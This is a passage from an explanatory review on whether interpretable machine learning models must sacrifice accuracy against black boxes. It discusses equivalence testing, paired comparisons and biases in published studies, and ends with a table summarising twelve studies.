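√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2.2 to 4.2 points, so the interpretable model could be anywhere from two points better to four points worse. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't mean the models are equally accurate.

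Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. Before looking at the results, they choose the largest gap they would ignore, say two points. They then assume that the true gap is at least that large and check whether the data rule this out. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2, which amounts to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error. Here the interval is −1.7 to 3.7, so the test fails. With the same accuracies, passing would take about 7,100 test cases per model. A team that only wants to rule out a loss can ignore the lower end of the interval.

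Testing both models on the same cases helps a great deal. Suppose these are the results for 1,000 shared cases:

| | Black box right | Black box wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model right | 830 | 10 |
| Interpretable model wrong | 20 | 140 |

The accuracies are still 84% and 85%, but the models agree on 970 cases, so only the other 30 add uncertainty about which is better. The standard error falls to about √30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.55 points, and the 90% interval narrows to 0.1 to 1.9. The models now pass the equivalence test, even though the black box is probably slightly better. Pairing helps more when the models disagree less often.

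*An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features* compares ten algorithms for distinguishing benign from malignant thickening of the womb lining. Logistic regression had the highest test AUC, 0.906, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 0.97. In paired tests, its lead of 0.022 over naive Bayes was significant, but its larger lead of 0.038 over a decision tree wasn't. This is probably because the tree's ranking of patients differed more from logistic regression's, which made the comparison noisier. None of the nine tests between logistic regression and the other algorithms would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

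When models are tested on different groups of patients, differences between the groups can hide or mimic differences between the models. In *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, a review of heart disease prediction, the average AUC is 0.78 across 15 tests of logistic regression and 0.82 across 16 tests of XGBoost. The intervals overlap, and nearly all the variation comes from differences between studies. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke treatment, reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning, yet describes machine learning as generally superior or equivalent. These findings may be consistent, because machine learning did slightly better in two studies the review cites as direct comparisons, but the review could be quoted for either side.

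By contrast, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, by Christodoulou and colleagues, has an interval narrow enough to be informative. In comparisons at low risk of bias, the interval rules out an average AUC advantage of 0.05 for machine learning over a model with an AUC of 0.75, but not an advantage of 0.01.

### Who picks the opponents

Researchers who propose an interpretable method usually also choose what to compare it with. For images and text, Ma and colleagues compared their model with a plain neural network of similar size, not with the convolutional networks and transformers people normally use. They say their model shifts the Pareto frontier, but they didn't measure interpretability. They treated their model as interpretable because of its form and the plain network as a black box.

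Some papers compare an interpretable model with one that has the same restriction. *Improving Explanations* asks people to rate how well they understand each feature in two datasets. Its method picks the ten most predictive features and keeps the five that people understand best, while the comparison model uses the five most predictive. Both models are limited to five features, so the comparison can't show how much that limit reduces accuracy.

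Comparisons can also be biased towards black boxes. Researchers who favour black boxes may compare them with old or badly tuned simple models, such as the 1984 CART trees that Rudin complained about, or an EBM without pair terms. They may also give the black box better data. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* rates three of its 12 studies as having a high risk of bias, and in all three the machine learning and logistic regression models used different predictors. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, an oncology review, repeats Christodoulou and colleagues' warning that biased comparisons tended to favour machine learning. It also cites a review of pregnancy care that found most models at high risk of bias, with little difference between regression and machine learning.

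Trying more models of one kind gives that kind an advantage too. Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, reviewed 90 studies with 1,439 models, of which 1,163 used machine learning. That is about 13 machine learning models per study and three others. Zhang and colleagues then compared the best machine learning model in a study with the best logistic regression. Even if all the models were equally good, the luckiest of 13 would tend to outscore the luckiest of three. If chance moved each AUC by about 0.02, independently, the expected advantage would be about 0.016. (In practice it would be smaller, because models tested on the same patients share some of their luck.)

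Despite this, the difference wasn't significant for premature birth (p = 0.07) or for babies small for their age (p = 0.31). Machine learning did significantly better at predicting stillbirth (p = 0.03). But only 11 studies covered babies small for their age, so that test could have missed a real difference. Almost all 90 studies also had a high risk of bias.

Easy benchmarks leave little room for models to differ. In Ma and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, all six versions of the two models scored between 97.9% and 98.2%. Adding easy cases to a harder test has a similar effect. Suppose two models get 60% and 70% of 200 difficult cases right. If the test also includes 800 cases that both models always get right, their scores become 92% and 94%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to two. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a real example from fertility treatment, where including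 many obvious cases inflated a black box's AUC.

### Twelve studies side by side

Earlier sections describe these studies in detail. The last column gives each study's own verdict.

| Study | Task | Black-box baseline | Interpretability measure | Both axes measured? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breiman | ten datasets | random forest | his own letter grades | no | trade-off |
| Angelino and colleagues | reoffending | random forest, COMPAS | number of rules | only for the rule lists | similar accuracy |
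| Kruschel and colleagues | 20 tables | commonly used models | model form and plots | partly | no strict trade-off |
| Obster and colleagues | counting cyclists | several types | ranks from a survey, number of parameters | yes, with borrowed ranks | trade-off only among interpretable models |
| Gosiewska and Biecek | 30 tables | boosted trees and others | one divided by number of parameters | yes | no significant loss |
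| Bell and colleagues | failing students, house prices | random forest, XGBoost | users' answers and ratings | not for XGBoost | no trade-off |
| Hammann and Wouters | cost of car parts | boosted ensemble | experts' ratings | yes | trade-off |
| Singh and colleagues | 65 tables | TabPFN and others | a language model's answers | yes | new models improve on an existing trade-off |
| Koh and colleagues | knee x-rays, birds | ordinary network | accuracy of named concepts | yes | none on knees, some on birds |
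| Shen and colleagues | photographs | same network without concepts | share of accuracy kept | yes, but they overlap | both rise together |
| Colin and colleagues | photographs | none; six networks compared | users' clicks | yes | no significant relation |
| Gao and colleagues | Python code | ordinary transformer | connections in a circuit | yes | trade-off at a fixed size |

Six of the twelve verdicts are against a trade-off, three are in favour and three are mixed. These studies aren't a random sample of the literature, so we can't tell from this count what most papers find. The evidence behind the six negative verdicts also varies in strength. Angelino and colleagues and Kruschel and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they compare accurate interpretable models directly with black boxes. Gosiewska and Biecek, and Colin and colleagues, rely on tests that could easily have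 missed a real effect. Shen and colleagues include accuracy in their interpretability score. Bell and colleagues' verdict is about what users understood, and their best black box was still a point more accurate.

The papers that found a trade-off have weaknesses too. Breiman didn't measure interpretability, and Hammann and Wouters chose their three models because they expected a trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that wider models could improve both performance and interpretability, though this took a great deal of computing. Only three of the twelve studies asked people to use or judge the models.

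### What a fair comparison has to report

*Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* checks its studies on five points. The validation has to be sound, and both kinds of model need the same candidate predictors and the same approach to selecting variables, handling continuous measurements such as age, and dealing with rare outcomes. A fair test of the trade-off should also report:

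- the tuned version of the best model of each kind, how many models the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose between them;
- the gap on each dataset, with an interval from paired predictions and a margin chosen in advance;
- the interpretability measure and any size limit, also chosen in advance;
- the interpretability of the complete model that makes the predictions, including any part that its description leaves out;
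- the score of a naive guess and the best published score on the same data, so that readers can see how much room there was for a gap.

The report should also include the work that went into each model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that matching a black box's performance with an interpretable model takes considerable expert knowledge, which it describes as a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency. Equal accuracy means less if a team spent six months on the interpretable model and an afternoon on the black box.
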